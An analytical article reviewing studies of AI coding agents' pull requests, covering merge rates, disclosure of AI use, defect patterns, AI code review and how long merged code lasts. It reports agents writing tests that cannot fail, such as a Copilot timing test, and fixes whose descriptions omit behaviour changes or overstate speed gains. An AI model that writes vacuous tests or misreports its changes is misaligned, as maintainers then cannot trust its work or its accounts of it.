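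At crewAI, which makes tools for building teams of AI agents, other people by contrast approved 205 of 284 human PRs but only 31 of 283 agent PRs. In one case, the agent Devin proposed deleting two lines that duplicated some results. Two minutes later a maintainer's account posted a review written by AI agents, but no approval followed, and Devin closed the PR for inactivity after eight days. Four weeks later a developer proposed deleting the same two lines. Another contributor approved the change within seven minutes, and the developer merged it seven minutes after that.

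This is close to a natural experiment, since the code was the same and only the submitter differed. But it's only one case, and it doesn't show that anyone considered and rejected Devin's version. The developer may simply have asked a colleague to take a look. An agent's contribution can be overlooked this way if nobody asks for it to be reviewed, even when every reviewer is fair.

Reviewers also seem to judge agents by their record, as they do people. Qi and colleagues examined 1,262 PRs from before late October 2025 in which agents tried to make software faster. Projects merged 37% of the PRs they closed when they had never received one from that agent, and 70% when they had already merged at least 20 from it. The type of problem, the presence of tests and the attached measurements made no detectable difference. Some projects may just be more welcoming to everyone's agents, and developers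 who merge their own agent's work build up its record quickly. But it isn't prejudice to treat an agent with a good record better than an unknown one.

### What a merge proves

If reviewers often accept work without checking what it does, acceptance rates are a poor measure of quality for people and agents alike. Qi and colleagues tested this by running 30 merged performance fixes. They built each project before and after the change and timed the same operation on three input sizes. A fix counted as successful if it made the operation at least 5% faster on the largest input and achieved any specific gain claimed in its description.

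Of the 30 fixes, 18 succeeded, three sped up the software by less than promised, six made no significant difference and three made the software slower. Fourteen also changed what the software did in ways that their descriptions didn't mention. One replaced a slow search with a faster one that couldn't find an entry if the entries had been added in descending order. Another, meant to limit how often each client could make requests, let blocked clients back in once more than 1,024 were active.

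The tests that came with the fixes would rarely have revealed these problems. In 17 of the 28 cases where the researchers could run a fix's own tests on the old code, the old code passed too, so those tests couldn't show whether the fix did anything. In a similar case outside this group of 30, Copilot added a test requiring a function to finish within 100 milliseconds, although the old version took about 0.04 milliseconds.

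Some AI contributions seem to be merged without anyone reading them. The owner of wavesurfer.js, a tool for displaying sound waves, merged a Codex fix four minutes after opening it. The fix was supposed to store data so that the program wouldn't have to recompute it, but it never stored the data. The PR had no review or comment, which is typical of quick merges like this one. Of 306 performance fixes that developers merged from their own agents, 209 were merged within an hour, and 97% of those 209 had no written human feedback.

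Nine failures out of 30 probably overstates the problem for agents in general. Qi and colleagues chose fixes that were easy to build and time, which favoured small changes whose gains easily disappear. They also didn't run any merged human fixes, so agents may be no worse than people. They ran 23 rejected fixes and reproduced the claimed gain in only six, but they chose and tested those differently from the 30, so the results don't show whether maintainers can tell good fixes from bad ones.

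A merge shows that someone with the authority to accept a change did so. It is some evidence of quality if an independent reviewer examined the change, but very little if the person who launched the agent merged its work within minutes. Equal merge rates therefore wouldn't show that AI and human code are equally good, and the lower merge rate for disclosed agents doesn't show that their code is worse.

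### The incentive to hide AI use

Whatever causes the disclosure gap, a contributor who hears about it may decide to hide her use of AI. Suppose a project would merge 80% of her PRs if she hid it and 72% if she disclosed it, roughly the gap that Barrak and colleagues found in their second sample. If maintainers discover hidden AI use with probability q and then refuse the PR, hiding it gives her an 80% × (1 − q) chance of a merge, which is higher than 72% when q is below 10%. If they would also refuse her next PR, which otherwise had the same 80% chance, hiding AI use would lose its advantage once q reached 5%.

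Careful and careless contributors have the same incentives when deciding whether to disclose AI use. That would change if the gap came entirely from how Copilot and Devin submit their work, because a developer who had read her agent's code would then lose nothing by mentioning the agent. But she has to decide based on how she expects reviewers to react, and the experiment by Gai and colleagues suggests that some would think less of her. Women may have more reason to worry, since disclosing AI use lowered their ratings by 0.83 points on the experiment's 11-point competence scale, twice the drop for men, according to Dataconomy.

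People change their behaviour when others can see that they use AI. Almog (2026), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, hired 450 remote workers to sort images using AI recommendations, and offered them the chance of more work if an evaluator liked their results. When the evaluator could see how much they relied on AI, they followed its recommendations less often and did the job worse. This suggests some people would rather do worse work than be seen relying on AI. But the workers weren't writing software and couldn't hide their AI use, so the experiment doesn't show how many contributors would hide theirs.

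Nobody knows how many contributors hide AI use. In the infrastructure data, disclosed agent PRs stayed between about 700 and 1,300 a month from mid-2025, while silent ones grew until they far outnumbered them. That growth isn't good evidence of concealment, because somebody who wanted to hide an agent would also have deleted its name from the commits. Many silent PRs probably come from people who kept their tool's default settings.

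Supporters of disclosure can answer the incentive problem by arguing that the penalty isn't fixed. If familiarity explains the results at Microsoft, the penalty should shrink as more maintainers use AI themselves. Projects can also reduce it by promising not to reject work for its label, as the OpenInfra Foundation does. Punishing honesty also hurts the project. Atlassian's *New research shows honesty about AI use at work is backfiring* (2026) argues that when workers stop talking about AI, organisations can no longer learn from what works or catch what doesn't. Atlassian sells software to workplaces and was writing about employees, but maintainers also can't tell whether one tool's PRs keep failing in the same way if contributors hide their AI use.

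Disclosure can also help reviewers. In the eye-tracking experiment, the label included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code, and 14 of the 32 participants used the prompt. Some checked the code against it as if it were a list of requirements, and others read it as background documentation. A reviewer who knows that a contributor asked only for a leap-day fix can see that a change to time zones wasn't part of the request.

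About half of the AI policies that Hora and Robbes studied require disclosure. Disclosure is more useful when it includes details, as the Linux kernel's guidelines call for, than when it only states whether the contributor used AI. The details give the reviewer something to check and let a careful contributor show her care. They don't remove the incentive to hide AI use, since a careless contributor can still say nothing or have a model write them. So a maintainer can use disclosure to decide where to look first, but she shouldn't review a PR less closely because it discloses no AI use.

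## How the mistakes of models differ from those of people

If models make different mistakes from people, labeling model-written changes can help maintainers know what to look for. Earlier findings on whether they do are mixed. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (2026) cites one study in which code from Codex, an early OpenAI coding model, shared common mistakes with human code, and another that found ten bug patterns unlike those of people.

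### The same functions, written by people and by models

Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026), in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, collected 787,562 functions (small named units of a program) that people had written for about 34,000 open-source projects. They gave three models each function's opening line and its author's description, and had each model write its own version. The models, all well behind today's best, were DeepSeek-Coder, Qwen2.5-Coder and one from OpenAI (GPT-3.5 for Python and Java, gpt-oss-20B for C).

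Improta and colleagues then checked every version with static analysers, which search code for suspicious patterns without running it. They sorted the findings by Orthogonal Defect Classification, which groups defects by the kind of change that would fix them. For example, an assignment defect needs a different value, a checking defect needs a missing check, and an interface defect needs a change to how pieces of code call each other. These categories allow comparisons between languages whose analysers use different rules.

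| Language | Most common type in human code | What stood out in the models' code |
|---|---|---|
| Python | Interface (56%), mostly code that uses another class's internal parts | Assignment, led by inputs that the function never uses |
| Java | Algorithm (48%), such as logic with too many branches | Varied by model; a third of DeepSeek's findings concerned how it organised functions and classes |
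| C | Interface, mostly neighbouring inputs that a caller could swap by mistake | Also interface, but with more unused inputs |

Improta and colleagues conclude that models repeat simpler mistakes than those in human code, which has the problems of mature projects. In C, unused inputs made up 7.8% of the problems found in human code and between 11.8% and 31.5% of those in the models' code. The experiment probably caused some of this difference, because the models' code had to accept inputs chosen for a larger program that the models weren't shown.

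The totals depend heavily on what one counts. A single rule, against using parts of a class whose names begin with an underscore, produced 47% of the findings in human Python, and programmers often break it on purpose. The models' functions were also about half as long. The study's totals and average lengths give this comparison for Python:

| Findings in Python | People | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
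| Per function | 1.50 | 0.65 |
| Per function, without the underscore rule | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Per 1,000 lines | 118 | 95 |
| Per 1,000 lines, without the underscore rule | 62 | 92 |

GPT-3.5 did better than people per function, but it had about 50% more findings per line when that one rule was excluded. Its functions may also be short because they leave things out. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models often omitted error handling and unusual cases, and an analyser often can't detect such omissions.

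The models also differed widely from each other. In Java, the analysers flagged 27% of the functions written by Qwen, 34% of those by people, 35% by GPT-3.5 and 70% by DeepSeek. A stricter bar for all AI code would have held Qwen, which did better than people, to the same standard as DeepSeek, which did far worse.

Security findings depended on the language. In Java, between 6% and 20% of the models' functions had at least one, compared with 3% of people's. In Python, GPT-3.5's code had six times as many findings as people's code for a kind of flaw that can let an outsider run commands on the computer.

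In C, code written by people had 13,565 serious findings, compared with between 5,941 and 11,491 for each model. Most were buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. This is the study's clearest example of an error that models make less often than people, but much of the difference is because the models' functions are shorter. Per 1,000 lines, people had about 1.8 serious findings, gpt-oss 1.5, Qwen 1.9 and DeepSeek 5.8.

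Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8 from May 2026, on 600 tasks chosen for the errors that older models had made on them. Its functions were nearly as long as people's in Python and Java and about four fifths as long in C. Its code had a similar mix of defects to people's and almost the same number, 933 compared with 947. It still had security findings more often, in 30.2% of the tasks compared with 22.7% for people's code, and the gap was clearest in Python (28.0% and 15.5%). The selection of tasks may make this comparison harder on models than on people.

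### Changes that solve the wrong problem

Static analysis can't check whether a function does what its description specifies. *A Survey of Bugs in AI-Generated Code* (Gao, Tahir and colleagues, 2025) reviews research that also covers such errors. Its latest version includes 126 studies published up to June 2026. Of these, 83% reported functional bugs, in which the code does the wrong thing, and 48% reported syntax bugs, which break the rules of the programming language. These are percentages of studies, so they don't show how often models make each error.

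Across OpenAI's models from GPT-2 to GPT-4o, low-level errors became less common, while errors of logic and meaning became more prominent. Gao and colleagues advise caution about this trend because researchers had studied some of these models far more than others. Half of the studies used standard collections of mostly short programming exercises, and only one examined Claude Code. Still, the trend makes sense, since an agent can run its code and fix anything that crashes, but gets no error message when it misunderstands the task.

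An invented version of the leap-day bug shows how this can happen. The function below used to reject any day beyond the end of the month, and its table gave February 28 days. A user reported that it crashed on 29 February 2024. A model proposes this fix and a test:

```python
def read_date(year, month, day):
    last_day = DAYS_IN_MONTH[month - 1]
    if day > last_day:
        day = last_day      # previously: raise ValueError
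    return date(year, month, day)

def test_leap_day():
    assert read_date(2024, 2, 29) is not None
```

The crash is gone, but the function now returns 28 February instead of 29 February. It also turns 31 April into 30 April, where it used to report an error. The test meets a common requirement for evidence because it fails on the old code and passes on the new code. A proper fix would work out how many days February has in the given year, and a proper test would check that the function returns 29 February.

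People write fixes like this too, but a model's version may be harder to notice because it looks tidy. Its description might read "now handles out-of-range days by using the last valid day of the month". A reviewer who checks the code against this description will find that they match, and she has to go back to the user's report to see that the fix is wrong.

Improta and colleagues offer some evidence that tidiness is a poor sign of quality in code written by models. They measured how predictable each function's structure was, much as one might measure how easy it is to guess the next word in a text. Among functions written by people, the less predictable ones had slightly more defects, which gives reviewers some reason to slow down at odd-looking code. In Python written by DeepSeek and Qwen, the more predictable functions had more defects. All these correlations were weak, and GPT-3.5's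 code followed the human pattern.

Clear explanations also influence which fix people prefer. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, asked 111 master's students and 14 professionals to choose between paired security fixes, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Apart from correctness, participants favoured fixes that clearly explained how they removed the weakness. That preference is sensible if the explanation is right, but a model can explain a bad fix just as clearly. The experiment measured preferences, so it doesn't show how often a good explanation hid a fault.

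The best recent measurement of how well reviewers catch such faults is *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), which tested AI reviewers on 90 fixes that coding agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All 90 had passed a standard benchmark's tests, but 55 were wrong according to stricter tests and a further check of each fix. In November 2026, three Claude 5.5 models reviewed every fix at three levels of effort, and could run the code and write their own tests. The best combination of model and effort level accepted 45% of the wrong fixes, and the worst accepted 78%. The models rejected the fix in only 27 of the 315 reviews of correct fixes.

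These results may make the reviewers look worse than they were, because for 32 of the 55 wrong fixes, the stricter test may have checked for behaviour not requested in the original bug report. The same caution applies to Shen and colleagues' finding that stricter tests reject 18.6% of the benchmark fixes that passed the original tests. Comparable figures for human reviewers are hard to find, so the claim that people miss more of AI's errors than of each other's is plausible but largely untested.

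### Invented packages and functions

Models sometimes write code that relies on a plausible-sounding package, function or setting that doesn't exist, which is a form of hallucination. The survey by Gao and colleagues doesn't report how often this happens, and only a small proportion of the studies it covers explicitly attribute the bugs they found to hallucination. Rates from models that only write code would be a poor guide to current agents anyway, because an agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself.

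A model's call to a function that doesn't exist can sometimes pass the tests. In Python, such a call fails only when the program reaches that line. If the line is in code that handles a rare error, the tests may never run it.

If a model often suggests the same nonexistent package, an attacker can publish harmful software under that name. The agent's installation then succeeds without warning. People create a similar risk when they misspell a package's name, though two people are less likely to make the same mistake.

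A project can protect itself by checking every new dependency, meaning outside software that a change adds. An automatic check can show how long a package has existed and how many people use it, and a maintainer can decide whether the project needs it. These checks are just as useful when a person chose the package. Most small fixes, including the leap-day fix, don't add a dependency.

### What models notice when they review

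Models now review code as well as write it, so it also matters which bugs they notice. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) took 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that maintainers fixed over the next 18 months. It then had ten models, most from 2026, search the old code. No model found more than 20.8% of those bugs, and at most 8.1% of any model's reports matched one.

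Most of the other reports were still correct. A panel of AI judges tried to trigger each reported bug and confirmed 85% of those on which it reached a verdict. A blind check by hand agreed with the panel on 93% of the 131 reports on which both reached a verdict. The models found different kinds of bugs from those that maintainers fixed.

| Kind of bug | Share of maintainers' fixes | Share of agents' findings |
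|---|---|---|
| Wrong arithmetic or comparison | 9.9% | 18.5% |
| Extreme value that the code doesn't handle | 9.1% | 13.9% |
| Missing case for a supported kind of input | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| Missing entry in a lookup table | 5.1% | 0.7% |
| Incorrect public type declaration | 4.5% | 1.1% |

Paina and colleagues suggest that people notice bugs when they run the software, while agents mostly read the code. Bugs that appeared only in a specific environment made up 10.8% of those maintainers fixed and 4.7% of those agents found. An AI reviewer might therefore be good at spotting a wrong comparison in a date function, but worse at noticing that it must also accept an older date format.

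An agent can submit a correct fix for a real bug that the project doesn't need. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two thirds of the valid bugs that agents report would go unfixed for at least ten years. Some of those bugs may still matter, since maintainers may not know about them or have time to fix them.

### When many models make the same mistake

A programmer who misunderstands leap years may introduce a bug into one or two projects, while a popular model that makes the same mistake could introduce it into hundreds. The average number of bugs per project might be no higher, but they would all be alike, so an attacker who found a security flaw in one project could try it on the rest. Identical bugs are also easier to find and fix everywhere once somebody has recognised the pattern.

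Different models may share weaknesses too. For *Assessing the Quality and Security of AI-Generated Code*, Sabra, Schmitt and Tyler (2025) had five models write Java code for 4,442 tasks, then checked it with an analyser sold by their employer, Sonar. In each model's code, bugs made up 5% to 8% of the analyser's findings and security flaws about 2%. The researchers see this similarity as a sign of common weaknesses, but they didn't analyse any human code, so it might come from the analyser's rules. Improta and colleagues provide better evidence, having found that in all three languages the models' code was statistically more like other models' code than like people's.

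A second review is less useful when the reviewers share weaknesses. Suppose a change has 100 defects and each of two reviewers catches 70%. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer catches 21 of the 30 that the first missed, leaving nine. If they tend to overlook the same things, more than nine remain.

Different models tend to find and miss the same bugs. Paina and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, nine times on the same projects and compared its results with those of other models. The other models found a bug 87% of the time when all nine runs had found it, but only 5% of the time when none had. If they had found the same number of bugs at random within each type, both rates would have been between 12% and 17%. Most of these models came from other companies, so choosing a reviewer from a different company doesn't remove this overlap.

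More AI review still helps somewhat, because runs differ in what they find. On average, only 57% of the findings from one Luna run turned up in another. Five runs of another model, Muse Spark 1.3, together found 26.7% of the maintainers' bugs, up from 15.9% for an average single run. The experiment used code from before 2025 and didn't have models review their own work, so their blind spots might be larger or smaller on newer code or code they wrote themselves.

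People and models seem to find quite different problems when they review code. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), ChatGPT reviewed 179 PRs that people had already reviewed. It suggested only 10% of the quality improvements that the human reviewers had, but about 40% of the additional problems it raised were meaningful. A person and a model together should therefore catch more problems than two similar models.

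Combining human and AI review doesn't always work so well. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The reviews drew their attention to additional minor problems, but the developers found no additional serious ones and saved no time. A maintainer may do better to read the change before looking at the model's comments.

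### How much of the risk comes from size

Agents also tend to submit larger changes, which alone makes a defect more likely. If each line independently has a chance r of containing a defect, the chance that a change of n lines contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

In the infrastructure data that Barrak and colleagues collected, the median human PR changed 71 lines and the median silent agent PR changed 302. If both kinds of code averaged one defect per 1,000 lines, the chance of at least one defect would be 6.9% for the human PR and 26.1% for the agent PR. The agent PR would be almost four times as likely to have a defect, even though its code would be no worse line by line. The assumed rate is plausible, since Sabra and colleagues' analyser flagged between 1.1 and 2.1 bugs per 1,000 lines.

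If models instead had 50% more defects per line than people, a 71-line change by a model would have a 10.1% chance of a defect, still far below that of a 302-line change by a person. The model would need more than four times as many defects per line as a person for the short change to be as risky as the long one.

A rule about the size of changes could therefore achieve much of what a rule about AI would. Closer review of every change over 200 lines would cover more than half of the silent agent PRs in those data and fewer than half of the human ones.

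Splitting a large change doesn't remove its defects. If a contributor divides 302 lines into four equal PRs, each has a 7.3% chance of a defect, but the expected total number of defects is unchanged. Splitting reduces the risk only if reviewers catch more defects in smaller changes or the contributor drops unnecessary lines.

The calculation also wrongly treats all lines as equally risky. A hundred lines of repeated settings may be safer than one line that controls who can log in. The bad leap-day fix changed only one line of the function, so a size rule would have missed it.

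### Which checks depend on who wrote the code?

Most of these differences are reasons to check certain kinds of change more closely, whoever wrote them. Projects should check that new dependencies are genuine. They should also check the security of Python code that passes outside input to the operating system, and the results for Claude Opus 4.8 suggest this is still especially important when a model wrote the code. But an automatic scan takes little effort, so a project can run it on everybody's code.

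Before reading a bug fix, the maintainer can take the correct result from the user's report. In the leap-day example, she would write down "29 February" and then look for a test that expects it. This check takes a minute and works equally well on a person's fix.

Correlated error is a better reason for a rule about all AI work. An AI reviewer is more likely to share the blind spots of another model than those of a person, so at least one person should read any change written by a model before it is merged. The evidence is indirect, because PROBE didn't test models on code that they had written. But the rule adds no work where a person already reviews every change, and it mainly prevents models from approving each other's work unsupervised.

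Rules based on one model's typical mistakes are harder to justify. A reviewer who learned to look for unused inputs by reviewing the older models' work would benefit less from that habit with Claude Opus 4.8, whose mix of defects was similar to that of people.

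## What happens to AI code after it is merged

A reviewer's decision to merge can be wrong, as it seems to have been for nine of the 30 merged performance fixes that Qi and colleagues re-ran. The acceptance bar exists to keep defects out, so defects found after merging are a better test of it than the merge itself. Researchers mostly measure later bug fixes, reverts (commits that undo an earlier change) and survival (how long code stays unmodified).

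All three measures are imperfect. A bug gets fixed only if somebody notices it, cares about it and has time to repair it. The bad leap-day fix that returns 28 February instead of 29 February might cause no complaints until February 2028. A revert is a clearer sign that maintainers regret a change, but they also revert sound changes that clash with a release, and they often repair a bad change instead of undoing it. Survival is the hardest to interpret, because developers rewrite good code to add features and leave bad code alone if nobody runs it. Code may also stay unmodified only because nobody has found its defects yet, as *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) points out.

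### Measuring how long code lasts

Some code is always too new for anyone to know how long it will last. Survival analysis is a set of statistical methods for this kind of incomplete data.

Suppose researchers follow 1,000 lines of code, and developers change 20 of them on day 10. Of the other 980 lines, 480 are so new that the study ends before they reach day 30. Developers change ten of the remaining 500 on day 30. The estimated share of lines still unmodified after 30 days is:

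(1 − 20/1,000) × (1 − 10/500) = 96.0%

Subtracting the 30 changed lines from the original 1,000 would give a surviving share of 97%, which is too high because observation of the newest lines ended before day 30. In general, if dᵢ of the nᵢ lines still unmodified and under observation change at time tᵢ, the share surviving to a given time is the product of the terms (1 − dᵢ/nᵢ) up to that time.

Researchers usually compare two groups with a hazard ratio, which is the rate at which lines change in one group divided by the rate in the other. If 10 in every 10,000 unmodified human lines change on a given day and the hazard ratio for agent code is 1.5, 15 in every 10,000 unmodified agent lines change that day. A ratio below 1 means agent code lasts longer. Each ratio comes with a 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. If that range includes 1, the difference could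 be due to chance.

A hazard ratio of 1.5 can mean a rise from 10% to about 15% or from 0.1% to 0.15%, so readers also need an absolute figure.

### More bug fixes, from a low base

In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) tracked the lines that people and agents added to 182 open-source projects between May 2025 and May 2026. When a later commit changed or deleted a line, they classified the purpose of that commit, using rules first and a language model for unclear cases. They compared agent lines only with human lines from the same project.

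Overall, developers changed agent code about as often as human code (hazard ratio 1.11, range 0.85 to 1.45). In the raw data, 75.8% of agent lines and 65.6% of human lines were unmodified at the end, but the agent lines were newer on average, so they had less time to change.

The reasons for the changes differed more. Agent lines received corrective changes (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) at 1.49 times the rate of human lines (1.05 to 2.12). Bug fixes accounted for most of this difference, and the differences for security fixes and reverts alone could be due to chance. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agent lines and 2.7% of human lines.

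Over six months, bug fixes left about 960 of every 1,000 agent lines untouched, compared with 973 of every 1,000 human lines. The difference of 13 lines doesn't mean 13 more bugs, because one fix can rewrite a dozen lines, including some that worked.

*Who Finishes the Job?* reports a similar gap for whole PRs, using older data. The researchers looked for fixes to the same file within 30 days of a merge, then used human annotators and a language model to judge whether each fix repaired the original change. Of the agent PRs, 22.9% had a later fix to the same file, but only 4.5% had one that repaired the PR itself.

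The comparison with people uses PRs merged by about the end of May 2025, which could each be followed for a full 30 days. Of these, 3.68% of agent PRs and 2.34% of human PRs needed a confirmed fix, a difference of about 13 per 1,000. Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent PRs (1.10 to 2.39). This figure isn't adjusted for PR size, so it doesn't show that agents' code was worse line by line.

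If confirmed fixes are a fair guide to defects, the residual risk formula implies that reviewers who catch 70% of defective changes would have to catch about 81% of the agents' defective changes to remove this gap. Their miss rate for those changes would have to fall from 30% to 18.5% (30% divided by 1.62).

Part of the gap may come from how easily agents produce fixes. The agent that opened the original PR also opened 69.6% of the confirmed fixes to agent PRs, and agents made close to half of the bug-fix changes to agent lines that Xia and Miller tracked. A developer who can hand a small bug to an agent may fix bugs that others would leave. For both people and agents, half of the fixes within 30 days arrived in the first week, so some probably finished work that its author had merged too early.

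Xia and Miller also found that when the agent-written share of a project's code was ten percentage points higher, the odds that a commit in the following month was corrective were about 8% higher. If a fifth of a project's commits were corrective, that would raise the share to about 21%. People's commits showed the same pattern, so agents weren't doing all of the extra repair work. Xia and Miller adjusted for the number of commits and each project's usual rate, but they don't report adjusting for general trends over time.

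### Reverts and security warnings

The results look better for some agents in *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026), which covers 37,623 PRs from December 2024 to July 2025. Agents opened 33,596 of them. For those that projects merged, Kraishan looked for reverts in the next 90 days.

| Who opened the PR | Merged PRs followed | With a revert within 90 days | Difference from people, per 1,000 PRs |
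|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 17,756 | 6.1% | 54 fewer |
| Claude Code | 267 | 10.5% | 10 fewer |
| Cursor | 946 | 11.4% | 1 fewer |
| People | 3,035 | 11.5% | – |
| Copilot | 2,094 | 12.5% | 10 more |
| Devin | 2,185 | 14.5% | 30 more |

Only the differences for Codex and Devin are larger than chance would easily explain. They point in opposite directions, so an average for all agents would hide both.

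The revert rates are doubtful. Kraishan counted a revert if a commit with a revert-style message touched the file that the PR had changed most. That commit may have undone somebody else's change to the same file, which would help explain why the human rate is as high as 11.5%. Files that are edited often have more of these commits, whoever wrote the PR. Only 9,750 of the agent PRs came from the 810 projects that supplied the human PRs, so the rate for Codex may be low partly because people used it in less active projects.

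On security, Kraishan's findings seem to contradict Xia and Miller's. Kraishan searched the lines added in 8,933 PRs, some of which were never merged, for risky patterns such as passwords written into the code. At least one appeared in 2.9% of agent PRs and 4.6% of human PRs. Claude Code was an exception at 9.5%, but its PRs were also by far the largest, with a median of 495 changed lines compared with 52 for human PRs. Per line, the differences between each agent and humans were negligible.

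Xia and Miller ran security scanners on the files before and after each commit. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people and 1.51 times as many severe ones. They also added dependencies with known vulnerabilities at 1.10 times the human rate, measured per line of the files that list dependencies. Some of these warnings will be false alarms, as will some of Kraishan's.

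The two studies counted different things (warnings per line and PRs with any warning) and covered different agents. Codex opened about two thirds of the agent PRs that Kraishan studied. Xia and Miller recognised agents by names and signatures in commits, and *Who Finishes the Job?* reports that fewer than 2% of Codex's commits carry any such mark. So Xia and Miller probably counted a lot of Codex's work as human. If Codex's code was relatively clean, as Kraishan's figures suggest, this would have made the agents they did identify look worse compared with people.

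### How the method can decide the result

To test how much such choices matter, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same code in 88 ways. They tracked 854,139 lines from 2,802 PRs that 215 projects had merged before August 2025, following them until the end of that year. Half of the analyses compared human code with Devin's, and the rest compared it with code from Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code, which they grouped as agents that developers supervise.

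For Devin, the hazard ratio for any kind of change could fall well below 1 or rise well above it:

| What the researchers counted | Hazard ratio for Devin | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Each line once, all projects together | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| The same, with third-party and generated files included | 0.39 | 0.15–1.04 |
| The same as the first row, without Devin's largest PR | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
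| Each PR once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
| Each block of adjacent lines once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| Each line once, compared only within the same project | 1.06 | 0.41–2.08 |

Devin's largest PR added 36,537 lines, 42% of all Devin's lines in the data, and developers later changed only 4.8% of the lines it added. This PR dominates Devin's result if every line has equal weight, but it counts the same as a one-line fix if every PR does. Both methods are legitimate, but weighting PRs equally probably suits a question about acceptance better, because maintainers decide on PRs rather than lines.

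Generated files also distort the comparison. Projects often store files that a program produces and replace them whole, which looks like thousands of changed lines. Almost all of these lines came from human PRs, and most came from a single file. Including them raised the share of human lines that developers appeared to change from 25.0% to 46.5%.

Researchers must also choose whether to treat lines from one project as independent evidence. A single commit that reformats a folder can change 5,000 lines, and counting these as 5,000 separate events greatly understates the uncertainty in the results. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab deliberately treated lines as independent, 15 of 22 comparisons across projects suggested that developers changed Devin's code sooner than human-written code. When they accounted for the links between lines in the same project, only three comparisons suggested this,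 about as many as when they shuffled the labels at random. Xia and Miller had accounted for these links, so their results don't have this problem.

The choice of comparison group also matters, because people use Devin in different projects from other agents. Only 31 of the 215 projects contained both Devin's code and people's. Within those 31, no analysis detected a difference between the two, but a difference smaller than roughly threefold would have been too small to detect. Results also vary widely between projects. In wandb/weave, developers changed 17% of the lines from supervised agents and 93% of the human lines. In lyqht/mini-qr, they changed 73% of the agent lines and 1% of the human lines, although the project had only 30 agent lines.

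Xia and Miller's main result is the one most affected by how researchers identify bug fixes. In one project, a commit titled "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow" changed 128 lines that Devin had written, mostly by restyling them. A rule that looks for the word "fix" counts this commit as a bug fix, but two of three language models classified it as cleanup. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated the comparison of corrective changes on their own data, the hazard ratio for agents was 0.68 with keyword rules and 1.37 with language models. Either could be due to chance.

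The language models' labels are more believable than the keyword rules' labels because they agreed with a person's labels about as well as a second person's did, while the keyword rules agreed much less. Xia and Miller's combination of rules and a language model matched hand labels very closely in a check of 100 commits, so that method may also be better than the simple keyword rules.

### Which findings survive

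These analyses give little support to the claim that agent code is disposable, merged quickly and soon rewritten. Code from supervised agents lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses, about as long in 19, and not as long in one. Copilot accounts for much of this result. In their earlier study, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab found a hazard ratio of 0.83 for all agents when each PR counted once, and no significant difference when each line counted once. These results show only that developers generally didn't change the agents' code sooner, not that it was better.

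The finding that agent code needs more bug fixes is less certain, but it has some independent support. Xia and Miller and *Who Finishes the Job?* found gaps of similar size using different data and methods, and the language models' ratio of 1.37 is in the same direction. However, the lower ends of the two ranges, 1.05 and 1.10, are close to 1, which would mean no difference. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab also found that about one in four commits that changed agent code repaired a defect, the same as for human code. Code from the agents of 2025 therefore seems more likely than not to have a modestly higher fix rate, but another careful study could overturn this finding.

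Kraishan had also reported that some agents' files needed fewer follow-up commits than people's. That difference disappeared when Rahman, Begoug and Shihab compared agents with people in the same projects. They didn't repeat the revert analysis, so the contrast between Codex and Devin remains untested.

People made 87.7% of the later commits that changed agent code. Although agents made most of the confirmed fixes to their own PRs, fixes were only a small part of all later changes.

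### Merging without review

Xia and Miller also asked why agent code fared so much worse in some projects than in others. For each of 177 projects, they calculated the ratio of how often developers changed agent lines to how often they changed human lines, and compared it with six features of the project. Only the share of merged PRs that nobody had reviewed was clearly linked to this ratio, which was about 6% higher for every ten-percentage-point increase in that share.

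If developers in a project that reviews everything changed agent and human lines equally often, the same model would predict a ratio of 1.75 in a project that reviews nothing. The range is 1.01 to 3.04, so the true link could be strong or almost zero. The ratio also counts all changes, not just bug fixes. A lone developer who reworks an agent's code every day would have a low review rate and a high rate of change without an unusual number of defects. All six features together explained only 6% of the variation between projects.

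*Who Finishes the Job?* found that, across all projects, the agent PRs that later needed a fix had received slightly less review. Within a project, however, PRs that had more review activity or took more commits to finish were more likely to need a fix, probably because difficult changes attract more review and still cause more trouble. A maintainer could treat many rounds of work as a warning sign and look at the PR again.

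Requiring a review for every PR is still reasonable. The rule would apply equally to people and agents but would change more for agents. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study in which 61.4% of agent PRs had no recorded human review.

### Merged code has already passed a bar

All these comparisons leave out the submissions that maintainers rejected. The quality of merged code depends on both how good the submissions were and how closely reviewers checked them, so it is hard to tell from these comparisons what the right acceptance bar is.

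In the invented project where AI-written submissions had more defects than human ones, closer review of the AI work brought the residual risk to 3.2% for both. A later study of that project would find that both needed fixes equally often. If the maintainers concluded from this that AI work needs no extra scrutiny and reviewed all submissions alike, the residual risk for AI work would rise to 5.0%.

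Unequal results can mislead in the opposite direction. Suppose 10% of AI submissions and 10% of human submissions have defects, but maintainers skim the AI work and catch only half of its defects, compared with 70% of those in human work. If they reject every submission in which they catch a defect, 5.3% of merged AI submissions and 3.2% of merged human submissions will still be defective. A study would find more fixes to AI code, which would seem to support a stricter bar, even though reviewing both equally closely would have removed the gap.

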